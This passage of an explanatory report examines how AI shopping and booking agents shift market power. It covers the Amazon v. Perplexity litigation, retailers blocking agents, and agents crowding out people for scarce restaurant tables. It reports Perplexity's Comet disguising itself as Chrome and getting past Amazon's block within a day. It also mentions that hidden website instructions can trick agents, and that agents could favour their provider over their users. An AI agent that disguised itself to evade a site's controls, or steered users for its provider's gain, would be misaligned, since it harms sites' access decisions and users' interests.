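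Gal and Elkin-Koren also thought software could combine many buyers into one large customer. This would hide how much each person was willing to pay and give the group more bargaining power. The software could refuse to buy from a suspected cartel, or place some orders with new sellers to help them get started.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. Their title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as those of learning prices and negotiating contracts, shape how companies organise themselves. Agents could do much of this searching and negotiating cheaply. Shahidi and colleagues expect the clearest losers to be firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose plans that don't suit their usage. Agents can also bargain more patiently than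 people. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental and talk to many landlords at once.

Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells its own agent, consider in *The Agentic Economy* (2025) how agents could weaken platforms. Platforms such as Amazon and OpenTable are useful partly because they give strangers a standard way to deal with each other. But if a diner's agent can ask a restaurant's agent for a window table and a dessert without nuts, neither side needs OpenTable's booking form. Platforms could still vet sellers and settle disputes, but customers could switch between them easily, so each platform would make less profit.

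Rothschild and colleagues don't assume that agents will weaken gatekeepers, and they contrast two ways the market could develop. In an "agentic walled garden", a provider decides which sellers its agent may deal with, much as Apple decides which apps enter its store. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other, just as any browser can open any website. The provider of a walled garden can keep out fraudsters and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but it also keeps the power of a gatekeeper. Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is very likely to survive in walled gardens, and also in an open web if a few directories dominate it.

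The market in late 2026 has features of both a walled garden and an open web. ChatGPT's restaurant bookings, which have three partners, resemble a walled garden. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which works through shops' own websites, is closer to an open web. Muse can try almost any website, but Meta controls it, so an agent can be open to every seller and still give its provider a good deal of power.

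In an interview for LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi said it is technically feasible for consumers to end up either bringing their own agents everywhere or using only those that platforms supply. He expects that what access companies allow, and what access regulators protect, will determine the result. He also thinks those decisions will be hard to reverse once the defaults are set.

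### When cheaper search does not lower prices

The internet mostly didn't make prices nearly uniform, though many economists had predicted it would, by much the same reasoning as in the headphone example. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they still had reason not to spend it searching. If that is right, agents might succeed where websites failed, because an agent's search takes little of the buyer's time.

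A less encouraging explanation is that most goods are not identical, and better search can make their differences matter more. Suppose a traveller wants a quiet hotel near a particular hospital with a step-free shower. An agent might find the one hotel that meets all these needs, and that hotel can then charge more because it has no close rival.

Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*. All eight also worked on *The Agentic Economy*. In their model, customers arrive one after another and put sellers through a series of pass-or-fail checks, and later customers learn from the results. When the same checks become easier to run, learning improves in the long run and consumers are better off. But more detailed checks can do harm. If the only record is that a caterer failed, later customers may avoid a good one that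 was simply busy on the dates people asked about. And when sellers set their own prices, more detailed search can weaken competition enough to leave consumers worse off, as in the hotel example.

Sellers can also change how they charge. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated thirty car-rental markets in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The contracts included a refuelling fee and a pre-ticked extra that the renter could cancel online. Half of the renters received an assistant, which saved them $13.70 per day when sellers couldn't change their terms. When sellers could, they lowered their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, and the assistant saved renters $8.70 per day. Renters without an assistant paid about the same as before.

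In this simulation, renters had more trouble cancelling the extra in time than reading the terms. Without help, they read the terms on 82.5 percent of days but cancelled in time on only 36 percent of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel for them, the cancellation rate rose to 97 percent. It fell to 13 percent if the seller accepted cancellations only by telephone, so a seller could undo most of the assistant's advantage with that rule. Real shoppers read the terms far less often than the simulated renters, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to actual savings.

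Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect easier search to increase competition between sellers, but they identify two ways the benefits could fall short. One is that an agent may misunderstand what its user wants. They describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited number of possible partners for the people they represent. When enough characteristics matter, even small errors in how the clones represent those people make the matches worse than if each person had met just two candidates. This result applies better to choices that depend on many personal characteristics, such as choosing a flatmate, than to purchases such as headphones.

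Errors also do more damage when many agents share them. Independent random mistakes roughly cancel out across a large market, but if agents all favour the same marketplaces, prices can stop reflecting what people want. This is more likely when the agents come from three large providers than when there are thousands of separately built agents.

Agents could also cause congestion by sending sellers too many requests. Suppose a thousand people each need a caterer and there are fifty to choose from. If each person asks two, the average caterer receives 40 requests and wins 20 jobs. If their agents ask all fifty, every caterer receives a thousand requests but still wins only 20 jobs on average. Caterers might then charge for quotes or ignore agents. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether congestion could erase the gains from easier search. As signs of congestion elsewhere, Shahidi and colleagues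 point to employers flooded with AI-written job applications and to the internet company Cloudflare, which now lets websites charge automated visitors for access.

### How a retail platform could adapt

A platform can also respond by changing what it sells and how much it lets AI decide. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products: the best, the cheapest and one in between. The platform hosts two and takes a fixed percentage of their sales, while the third is sold elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more between the two in percentage terms.

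With AI, shoppers can reach all three products. The AI ranks the products honestly, using accurate information about how much each shopper values quality and ignoring commissions. The platform decides whether the AI assists, by showing the shopper the top two products, or chooses one for the shopper to approve. Sellers set their prices knowing which method the platform uses. The results therefore describe what can happen even when an agent is loyal and has open access to sellers.

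The results depend on which products the platform hosted before. For example, suppose the keenest shopper would pay up to $500 for the best product, $300 for the middling one and $100 for the cheapest, and that other shoppers' limits range evenly down to zero. Without AI, shoppers give the less noticeable attribute 80 percent of its proper weight. The formulas of Guo and colleagues then give these results when an agent starts choosing and the platform keeps the same two products:

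| Products hosted | Price of the best product | Price of the other hosted product | Platform's commission income | Total benefit to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and cheapest | $168 to $115 | $17 to $5 | down 29% | up 41% |
| Best and middling | $94 to $115 | $28 to $30 | up 18% | down 8% |

In the first row, the agent introduces the middling product, which competes closely with the best product and forces its price down. The second row fits the optimists' argument much less well. The agent introduces only the cheapest product, which is a weak competitor. It also gives quality its full weight, so a low price tempts fewer shoppers away from the best product, and the seller of the best product can charge more.

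Without AI, a platform prefers to host the best and the cheapest of the three products, because they compete less with each other. Once an agent can see all three, hosting affects only which sales earn a commission. In every case that Guo and colleagues could compare, no other AI design served the platform better than hosting the best and middling products and letting the agent choose. In this example, switching to that design from the arrangement the platform preferred without AI cuts its commission income by 19 percent, while shoppers gain 41 percent. With other product qualities, both can gain, both can lose, or one can gain at the other's expense.

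When the AI only assists, some shoppers end up worse off even though it ranks the best product first and that product's price has fallen. A middling product appears beside it, and the difference in price catches their attention. They buy the cheaper product and lose more in quality than they save.

The model leaves out some options that a real platform has, such as raising its commission. It still shows that a loyal agent with access to every seller does not always weaken a gatekeeper.

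### Loyalty, access and switching

The optimistic case depends on three empirical premises. The first is that *agents are loyal to their users*. In the headphone example, the agent saves the buyer about $22. It could instead send the buyer to a shop that charges $100 and pays the provider a commission, and the buyer would still do slightly better than by searching alone. Satisfied users are therefore weak evidence of loyalty. A better test is to give an agent a choice between an option that suits the user and one that pays the provider, and see which it picks.

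Payment could also influence which products an agent examines. In *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026), sellers can pay for the computing an agent uses to inspect their products. The more the platform charges sellers for this, the fewer products agents inspect and the worse consumers do. Platforms could therefore replace the fee for a top ranking with a fee for being inspected at all.

The optimistic case also assumes that *agents have open access to sellers*. If 45 of the 50 headphone shops block the agent, the lowest price it finds averages $86.67 instead of $80.78. That is still better than checking two shops by hand, so partial access is enough for goods that many shops sell. It doesn't help when a product's only seller blocks agents. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), existing terms and laws give platforms "practically unlimited discretion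 to block agent access". The open questions are how many important sellers and platforms use that discretion and whether they can block agents effectively.

The remaining premise is that *users can easily change provider*. How easily they can switch determines who keeps the $22. A provider that takes $15 of it will lose customers to one that takes $5 if switching is easy. Otherwise, the provider can keep most of the gains from easier search, and power moves from the old gatekeeper to the provider.

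In 2017, Gal and Elkin-Koren warned that users might be unable to take their personal history to a rival, and that the largest platforms would probably try to control shopping agents themselves. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke thought existing intermediaries would inevitably succeed in controlling them. Gal and Elkin-Koren replied that they were "not so pessimistic, at least not in the long run", because new technology tends to move the points of control. OpenAI's rise since then supports their view to some extent, but it doesn't show that users can leave OpenAI. Testing that would require data on how many people use a second agent for the same purchases, how many have changed provider, and what they lost when they did.

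## The case that sellers and existing platforms will keep the power

An agent can compare every flight to Denver, but to book one it needs an available seat, a website or protocol through which to order, and often an account in the user's name. Sellers and platforms control all of these, and can refuse the agent at any point. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, points out that payment companies can refuse too. Any one of these companies can block a purchase that would be legally valid by declining to deal with the agent.

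The strongest version of this view is that an agent is useful only for the services it can access. Someone whose agent can't buy from Amazon, book with Delta or check a bank balance has to do these things by hand, however well the agent reasons. If enough sellers refuse access, people will stop using the agent, so its provider needs the sellers more than they need the provider. The competitive bottleneck then works in reverse, because Amazon controls the only route to a user's Amazon account, even though OpenAI may control the only route to that user if they are loyal to ChatGPT.

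### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important test so far grew out of a dispute in November 2024. Perplexity, the AI search company, had a feature called Buy with Pro that placed users' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), complains in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that this broke Amazon Prime's terms and risked making returns difficult. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

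In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the page on the user's screen and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, and Amazon says that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether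 Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get past the barrier. On 31 October Kaba gave Perplexity three days to start identifying its agents, and Amazon sued in early November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that also lets companies sue, and on a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Its best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks onto one page, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

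Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that Judge Maxine Chesney's ruling on 9 March 2026 was the first to apply this reasoning to AI agents. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant away from Amazon while the case continued, though she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. She cited strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon's staff had spent many hours detecting and blocking Comet, which took the losses well past $5,000. But the order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal.

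On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA. Smith's opinion depends on the word "access", which the Supreme Court has interpreted as entering a computer system. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions. Smith therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's role was roughly that of a friend on the phone who looks at a shopper's photos of the shelves and suggests what to pick up, without entering the store.

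Smith was also concerned that, under Amazon's theory, customers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. The company argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which Smith considered too abstract to support the order.

The ruling is narrow. Smith did not decide what would happen if Perplexity turned out to control the Assistant more closely, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. Smith also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

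Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. This is the latest reported step, so whether Amazon's terms can keep Comet out appears to be unsettled.

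### Whose permission an agent needs

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so if Amazon lets a customer browse, compare and buy, the customer may use software to do it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at Amazon's checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate the shop by itself. Amazon instead compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says should respect the wishes of restaurants and airlines.

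Comet's Assistant is not very similar to either a browser or a delivery app. It may choose which kettle the customer buys, while Safari has no influence over that choice. It also differs from a delivery app, which brings a restaurant new customers under the app's own brand, because Comet's users already have Amazon accounts and Amazon has already agreed to sell to them.

The appeals court never decided whether a user's permission can override a site's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. The same question arises under contract law, where Perplexity's position is weaker. Amazon's customers have accepted its Conditions of Use, which, according to Kaba, require agents to identify themselves. If a court enforces those conditions, customers have no permission to use a disguised agent and so cannot pass that permission on to Comet.

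Even if Perplexity won every lawsuit, Amazon could still block Perplexity's agent whenever it recognised it, because a ruling that Comet breaks no law would not oblige Amazon to serve it. In practice, an agent needs a site's permission wherever the site can tell that it is an agent.

Where an agent runs therefore matters. Comet runs on the user's computer, so its visits can look like the user's. Muse runs in Meta's data centres, which makes it easier to recognise. It may also have a weaker legal defence, because Smith's reasoning relied partly on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's directly. Muse, the agent with the most users, is therefore more exposed to blocking than Comet, the agent Amazon went to court over.

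### Who blocked agents and who let them in

After Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch. Muse users then saw the message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, said that apps that shop at other companies' stores for their users should "operate openly" and accept a company's refusal to take part. Amazon also said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block, but at Muse's launch it had said that the agent uses passwords and payment details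 from secure storage without being able to see them.

Amazon's complaints about security deserve some weight, since researchers have shown that phishing pages and instructions hidden in websites can trick agents. But Amazon also has a commercial motive. It earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising, and agents don't look at advertisements. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that this might be the real issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which help shoppers find things they like and also let Amazon sell them more.

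Other companies followed in October. The Verge's reporting, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), covers four of them:

- JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts and cite security.
- Yelp admits only agents whose providers pay for its data licensing programme.
- Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets for users. The report gives no reason.

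A bank that worries about theft has reason to keep out every agent it can't verify, whereas Yelp will let agents in for a fee. Users have also reported that their agents no longer work on the websites of Cars.com and the railway company Amtrak, although neither company had announced a ban. These reports are weaker evidence of blocking, because people can't always tell a deliberate block from a page that an agent failed to operate.

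Several large sellers have allowed agents instead. Meta signed agreements that let Muse shop at Walmart, Best Buy, Gap and Sephora, among others, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects the companies that block agents to be those that, like Amazon, sell advertising shown to their visitors. Shopify makes its money from the merchants whose shops it runs, so it has less reason to care whether a person or an agent places the order.

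Many retailers give AI agents partial access. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. Walmart lets people find its products in Gemini, but when someone picks one, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Walmart can then suggest batteries to go with a toy, for example, and it learns what else the customer looked at.

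Some sellers, such as Walmart, admit agents but only through a channel the seller controls. FBT Gibbons considers these arrangements potentially more important than outright bans. Bans attract attention and lawsuits. A seller that controls the channel can take the agent's orders and still keep the customer's data, and few users will notice that the seller had a choice.

The blocks have not stopped Muse so far, since it still placed more orders than any other agent on Black Friday. But agents placed only a tiny share of all orders, which is also what one would expect if the largest online shop had blocked them.

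### Buy for Me and automatic enrolment

Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. FBT Gibbons infers that Amazon wants to control the agents people use to buy from other shops, while keeping rival agents from coming between Amazon and its own shoppers. The firm thinks this could attract scrutiny under American antitrust law, which restricts how a company may use power in one market to gain power in another.

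Neely's (2026) main objection in *Agentic commerce defaults* is that Amazon's Buy for Me includes shops by default, so a shop that doesn't want to take part has to notice and then email Amazon. Neely, who advises companies on technology, concludes that Amazon demands openness from agents that enter its store but not from its own agent when it visits other shops.

Amazon can partly defend Buy for Me, because it says publicly that agents should respect a seller's decision about whether to participate, and it lets shops opt out by email. Meta refused a similar request from Amazon, so by that standard Amazon treats other retailers better than Meta treated Amazon. But Amazon asked more of Perplexity, telling it to stay out until the two companies had agreed on terms. A small shop gets no such negotiation before Buy for Me includes it, and it may not have anyone watching for unusual orders.

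Google has used a similar default. Neely writes that in September it told merchants on Shopify that shoppers could buy their products inside Gemini and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. Google included eligible products automatically, whereas earlier in the year merchants had to apply for the same checkout. Merchants that want the sale to happen on their own site have to switch the feature off. Neely quotes Google's notice but no explanation for the change.

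Google could reasonably say that automatic enrolment helps small merchants, many of whom would never get round to applying and would then be missing from Gemini's answers. But customers may then never visit the merchants' own websites. Because most people leave default settings alone, automatic enrolment gave Google access to many shops without having to persuade each one.

These cases suggest that the right to refuse AI agents may not be enough for sellers to keep their power. Amazon could refuse Muse within days because it was monitoring its traffic, had engineers to build a block and could afford lawyers. A merchant that learns from an email that Gemini already sells its candles has the same right but is much less likely to be able to use it. AI providers can also refuse sellers. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to remove products or ban sellers that break its policies.

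### Who can afford to refuse

Whether a seller gains by blocking agents depends on how many of the agents' users will shop for themselves instead, and how much more the seller earns when they do. Suppose 100 people want to send agents to a marketplace that earns $7 on each order, plus $3 from advertising when a person does the shopping. If the marketplace admits the agents, it earns $700. If it blocks them and 80 people order for themselves, it earns $800, and it earns more by blocking as long as more than 70 do so.

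A shop with no advertising revenue earns $7 from an order whether a person or an agent places it. If it blocks agents and 80 of 100 customers come back to order themselves, it earns $560 instead of $700. Blocking agents would make financial sense only if other benefits, such as preventing fraud or keeping customer data, were worth more than $140 to the shop.

*A dominant marketplace* like Amazon does well on both counts. It has advertising to protect, and its customers already have accounts, saved cards and often a paid Prime membership. PYMNTS found that 59.7 percent of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. Some of those shoppers may have used Amazon's own assistant, so the figure may overstate how many came from elsewhere. It still suggests that many people who take advice from AI go to Amazon to buy.

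But the same figure shows the limit of Amazon's block. Someone who asks ChatGPT which headphones to get, and then types the model number into Amazon, gives Amazon the sale but ignores most of its advertising. Amazon has also tried to keep control of this earlier stage, when shoppers choose a product. By November 2025 it had barred the software that ChatGPT uses to look up live web pages, according to Modern Retail (2025). In May 2026 it put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default. These measures may keep Amazon's pages out of ChatGPT's answers, but they can't stop ChatGPT from recommending headphones using information from other sources.

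A bank can refuse agents with little risk of losing customers. If JPMorgan Chase blocks Muse, a Muse user with a Chase account has to log in personally, because no other company can show the account's balance. Few people would move their salary and standing orders to another bank to use an agent, at least until agents are much more useful. Admitting agents is also riskier for a bank than for a retailer, since a mistaken transfer is harder to undo than a mistaken order for headphones.

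Airlines are in a weaker position than banks. On a route with four airlines, an agent that can't book Delta may book one of the others, and a user who asked only for a cheap flight on Tuesday may not mind. A traveller who wants the only direct flight, though, will book it by hand if necessary.

A mid-sized retailer usually can't refuse agents without losing too many sales, because agents can buy the same headphones elsewhere. A retailer has more freedom to refuse if people specifically want its products. Tapestry, which owns Coach, can keep agents out of its checkout because someone who wants a Coach bag won't accept just any bag. Retailers of ordinary goods would have more bargaining power if they all refused, but each would then gain by letting agents in, and an agreement among competitors to shut agents out could break competition law.

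*A single restaurant* can reach customers in several other ways, including by phone, through its regulars and from people walking past. A popular one can easily turn agents away on Saturday night. But the booking platform often makes that decision. ChatGPT's bookings go through OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, and each sets the terms on which agents may use it. A restaurant that dislikes those terms can leave the platform, but it then also loses the diners who book there without an agent. It probably can't tell which of its online bookings came from an agent.

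Some sellers and existing platforms are therefore better protected than others. Controlling an account or something people specifically want is a strong defence, but having stock to sell offers little protection when fifty other shops have the same stock. Small businesses in particular may gain no power even if their platform keeps its own, and may mostly be choosing which intermediary to depend on.

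### How blocking could favour the largest providers

When Amazon refused Muse, Meta could turn to Walmart, Best Buy, Gap and Sephora. These retailers had good reason to negotiate because Muse was already on its way to 10 million users. A start-up whose agent has 10,000 users can offer a large retailer almost no sales, so the retailer may not respond to it.

Access fees make the difference worse. If a site charges every provider $1 million a year for a licence, a provider with 10 million users pays ten cents per user, and one with 10,000 users pays $100 per user. Yelp's actual prices may be lower or vary with use, but any fixed charge favours larger providers, and a provider may need licences from dozens of sites.

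Access can be expensive to obtain even when sellers and platforms don't charge for it. FBT Gibbons lists conditions they may impose, such as approved credentials, a particular protocol, and detailed logs of what the agent does. Many of these are sensible, since a shop that can identify an agent's provider knows whom to contact if the agent places a hundred wrong orders. But meeting each condition takes engineers and lawyers, which Meta and OpenAI already have.

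An agent that can shop at Walmart and Best Buy attracts more users than one that can't, and those extra users make the next retailer more willing to sign a deal with it. If each retailer decides it's safer to deal with two or three well-known providers and block everyone else, the market becomes concentrated even if none of them wants that.

Shared standards could reduce this advantage. The Universal Commerce Protocol, for example, lets an agent order from a shop without a separate contract. Shopify's decision opens many shops to agents at once, which should help small agent providers more than large ones, since Meta could have negotiated with the biggest merchants anyway. But Shopify decides which agents qualify and could tighten the conditions later. An agent like Comet, which runs on the user's computer, can also work without agreements as long as sites fail to recognise it and the courts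 allow it.

The blocks that protect sellers today could therefore leave them facing fewer, stronger agent providers. If only Muse and ChatGPT can shop nearly everywhere, most people will have little reason to try a third agent, and sellers will have to go through Meta or OpenAI to reach them. Walmart could probably cope, because an agent that can't buy from Walmart is less useful. A shop that sells phone chargers would have to deal with the same two companies, but their agents would be about as useful without it.

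## How agents change who gets scarce tables, tickets and appointments

A restaurant with ten tables can't add an eleventh on Saturday the way a shop can order more phone chargers. Few restaurants raise their prices until only ten parties still want to come. Most charge the usual price and give the tables to whoever asks first. Driving tests, visa interviews and many doctors' appointments work much the same way, because public bodies charge a fixed fee or nothing. Musicians also often sell tickets for less than their fans would pay.

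On one view, agents will cause their sharpest conflicts over scarce tables, tickets and appointments, because price doesn't settle who gets them. A shopper with a worse agent may pay a few dollars more for headphones, but still gets them. When a hundred people want ten tables, if a better agent gets one person a table, someone else goes without. A popular restaurant can refuse to pay commissions and still fill its tables, but that doesn't help the diners who miss out.

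### Why constant checking pays

Suppose a diner cancels and a table appears on a booking site at a random moment. A person who checks the site once an hour would find the table after 30 minutes on average, if it were still there. An agent that checks 200 times an hour, or every 18 seconds, would find it after nine seconds on average. The chance that the person checks within those nine seconds is 9 in 3,600, or one in 400.

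The agent loses this advantage when it meets a faster one. Against an agent that checks every second, the agent that checks every 18 seconds gets the table only about one time in 36. Its owner therefore has a reason to check more often, and so does everyone else. If they all end up checking once a second, each has the same chance as when they all checked once an hour, but the booking site has to handle 3,600 times as many requests. (Hadfield and Koh expect similar congestion wherever agents make asking almost free.)

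Many restaurants release their tables at a fixed time, such as noon, a few weeks ahead. Getting one then depends less on how often someone checks for openings than on how quickly they can choose a time, enter a name and confirm. An agent that already has these details can finish booking while a person is still typing.

First come, first served isn't entirely fair, because it favours people who know when tables are released and can check their phones then, which a nurse in the middle of a shift usually can't. An agent could give the nurse the same chance as an office worker, and ChatGPT's restaurant bookings are available even on the free plan. If everyone had an equally good agent, booking would become something like a lottery. The risk is that some people will have an advantage until then, and that people who pay more will get better agents.

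Agents also remove the effort that discourages casual bookings. Someone who sets an alarm and spends ten minutes trying to book probably wants to go. When booking takes no effort, people may request tables they are only vaguely interested in, and may hold several while they decide.

### What happened in restaurants from August to November 2026

The best-documented case involves 4 Charles Prime Rib, a small Manhattan steakhouse that takes bookings through Resy. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Resy banned an entrepreneur in August because his AI agent had looked for a table there "hundreds of times every hour of the day". A Taiwanese news report, *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (曾, 2026), describes the diner as an investor at a venture capital firm, puts the peak at about 200 requests an hour, and calls the penalty a temporary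 suspension.

This case involves one person and one account, but the agent is a personal one, not a reseller's bot. The number of requests could grow quickly if others did the same. Muse alone had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). If one in a thousand of those users had an agent check for a table 200 times an hour, booking sites would receive 2.2 million extra requests an hour.

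Resy's terms of use forbid diners to search or book with bots, but Resy lets people book through ChatGPT, so the ban applies only to software it hasn't approved. OpenTable has a similar partnership with Meta for Muse. Diners who build their own agents risk losing their Resy accounts, a risk they would avoid by using ChatGPT. Resy has a good reason for this distinction, since it can agree with OpenAI on how often ChatGPT may check for tables but can't make such agreements with the developers of thousands of unknown programs. The rule still gives Resy a say in whose agents may compete for tables, and the largest providers are the most likely to get permission.

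The other American evidence is mostly suspicion. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book Julius' Castle in San Francisco on OpenTable at noon, just as the restaurant released its tables. Every time slot Barmann chose was already taken, and within about 90 seconds the whole month was full. A week earlier, people had complained about a one-night pizza event at another San Francisco restaurant, A16. One of them, who had a table for two in the checkout, reported that everything disappeared within two seconds.

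People could have made these bookings without agents, though Barmann finds that hard to believe. If Julius' Castle released 25 tables a night for 30 nights, it would take 750 bookings to fill them, and a city of 800,000 could easily have several thousand people waiting for noon. A one-night event selling out in two seconds is harder to explain, although that could happen if it had very few tables and enough people clicked at once. Only OpenTable's records could show how many of these bookings agents made.

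Restaurants also complain about what happens after the booking. Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of the steakhouse Golden Steer, told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be canceled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five when only two people are coming. Barmann adds that restaurants that try to charge a cancellation fee may get a reply several pages long that reads as though a lawyer wrote it. Signorelli gave no figures, and a restaurant often can't tell how a customer made a booking. Still, the complaint is plausible, because an agent's user loses almost nothing by holding a second table unless the restaurant charges for it.

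Complaints came within days of Muse's British launch on 24 November. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) summarises Guardian reporting that restaurants were receiving automated enquiries by phone and online, and that some were reconsidering how much to rely on digital booking systems. It also notes that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption.

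Meta's Muse agent may have made few or none of the calls that British restaurants complained about. Kowalski (2026) points out in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* that nobody has confirmed Muse made them. Meta lets the agent place up to 20 calls a day, but when it announced the calling feature in mid-November, the feature covered only businesses in the United States. Other agents and older reservation bots could have made the same calls.

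Going back to telephone bookings might not help British restaurants much. It would stop software that only works on websites, but an agent that can speak can wait on hold for an hour without taking up its user's time.

### Appointments, driving tests, visas and tickets

Most evidence from outside restaurants concerns older bots, which are simple programs written for one website and usually run by resellers. They are still relevant because they show what happens when some people can make requests much faster than others.

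Automated buying has the longest record in tickets. New York's attorney general found in *Obstructed View* (2016) that one broker used a bot to buy 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within one minute. The broker meant to resell them, so fans could still get in by paying more. A personal agent that buys two tickets for its user does less damage on its own, but millions of people could have such an agent.

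The National Audit Office, which checks the British government's spending, reported in December 2025 that some learner drivers had paid resellers as much as £500 for a driving test. The official fee for a weekday test is £62. Long waits caused the problem, and bots made it worse by taking the early dates.

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller, Kübler and colleagues, 2021) reports black markets in many parts of the world for appointments to get visas and other official documents. Resellers book free appointments, such as visa interviews and passport renewals, then sell them to people who can't find one.

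*Medical appointments* offer a more encouraging example. In April 2021 a French engineer, Guillaume Rozier, launched Vite Ma Dose, a website that searched several booking services for open Covid vaccination appointments and showed the results to everyone. Its constant checking gave users an advantage over people who had never heard of it, but anyone could use it free, without having to pay for a faster version.

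There is little evidence about the new personal agents. Colville describes expert users whose agents booked tennis courts and registered them with new doctors, but this doesn't show that anyone else lost a court or an appointment as a result. So far, restaurants are the only businesses where a personal agent has clearly caused trouble by checking too often.

### Ten tables and a hundred people

Suppose a hundred people want the ten tables a restaurant has on Saturday. If all of them are equally quick, each has a one in ten chance. Now suppose that 60 of them use agents from one provider, and that those agents always book first. Each of the 60 now has a one in six chance, and the other 40 have none because all ten tables are taken before they can book.

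So far this is an ordinary speed advantage, but 60 of A's agents are trying to book ten tables, and only ten can succeed. A could choose among its users by drawing lots or by serving them in the order they asked. It could also sell the places to the highest bidders or let premium subscribers go first. If it puts premium subscribers first and ten of the 60 users have a premium plan, the other 50 get nothing.

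| How the tables go | Ten premium users of A | Fifty other users of A | Forty people without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally quick | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| A's agents are first, and A draws lots | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | none |
| A's agents are first, and premium users go first | certain | none | none |
| The restaurant draws lots among all requests | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

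The 50 ordinary users do worse than if nobody had an agent, but they probably don't know it. Each sees a message that no table was available, which is true, and an audit trail would show that the agent tried. The restaurant sees a full dining room and the premium users are satisfied, so only A has the information to work out what happened.

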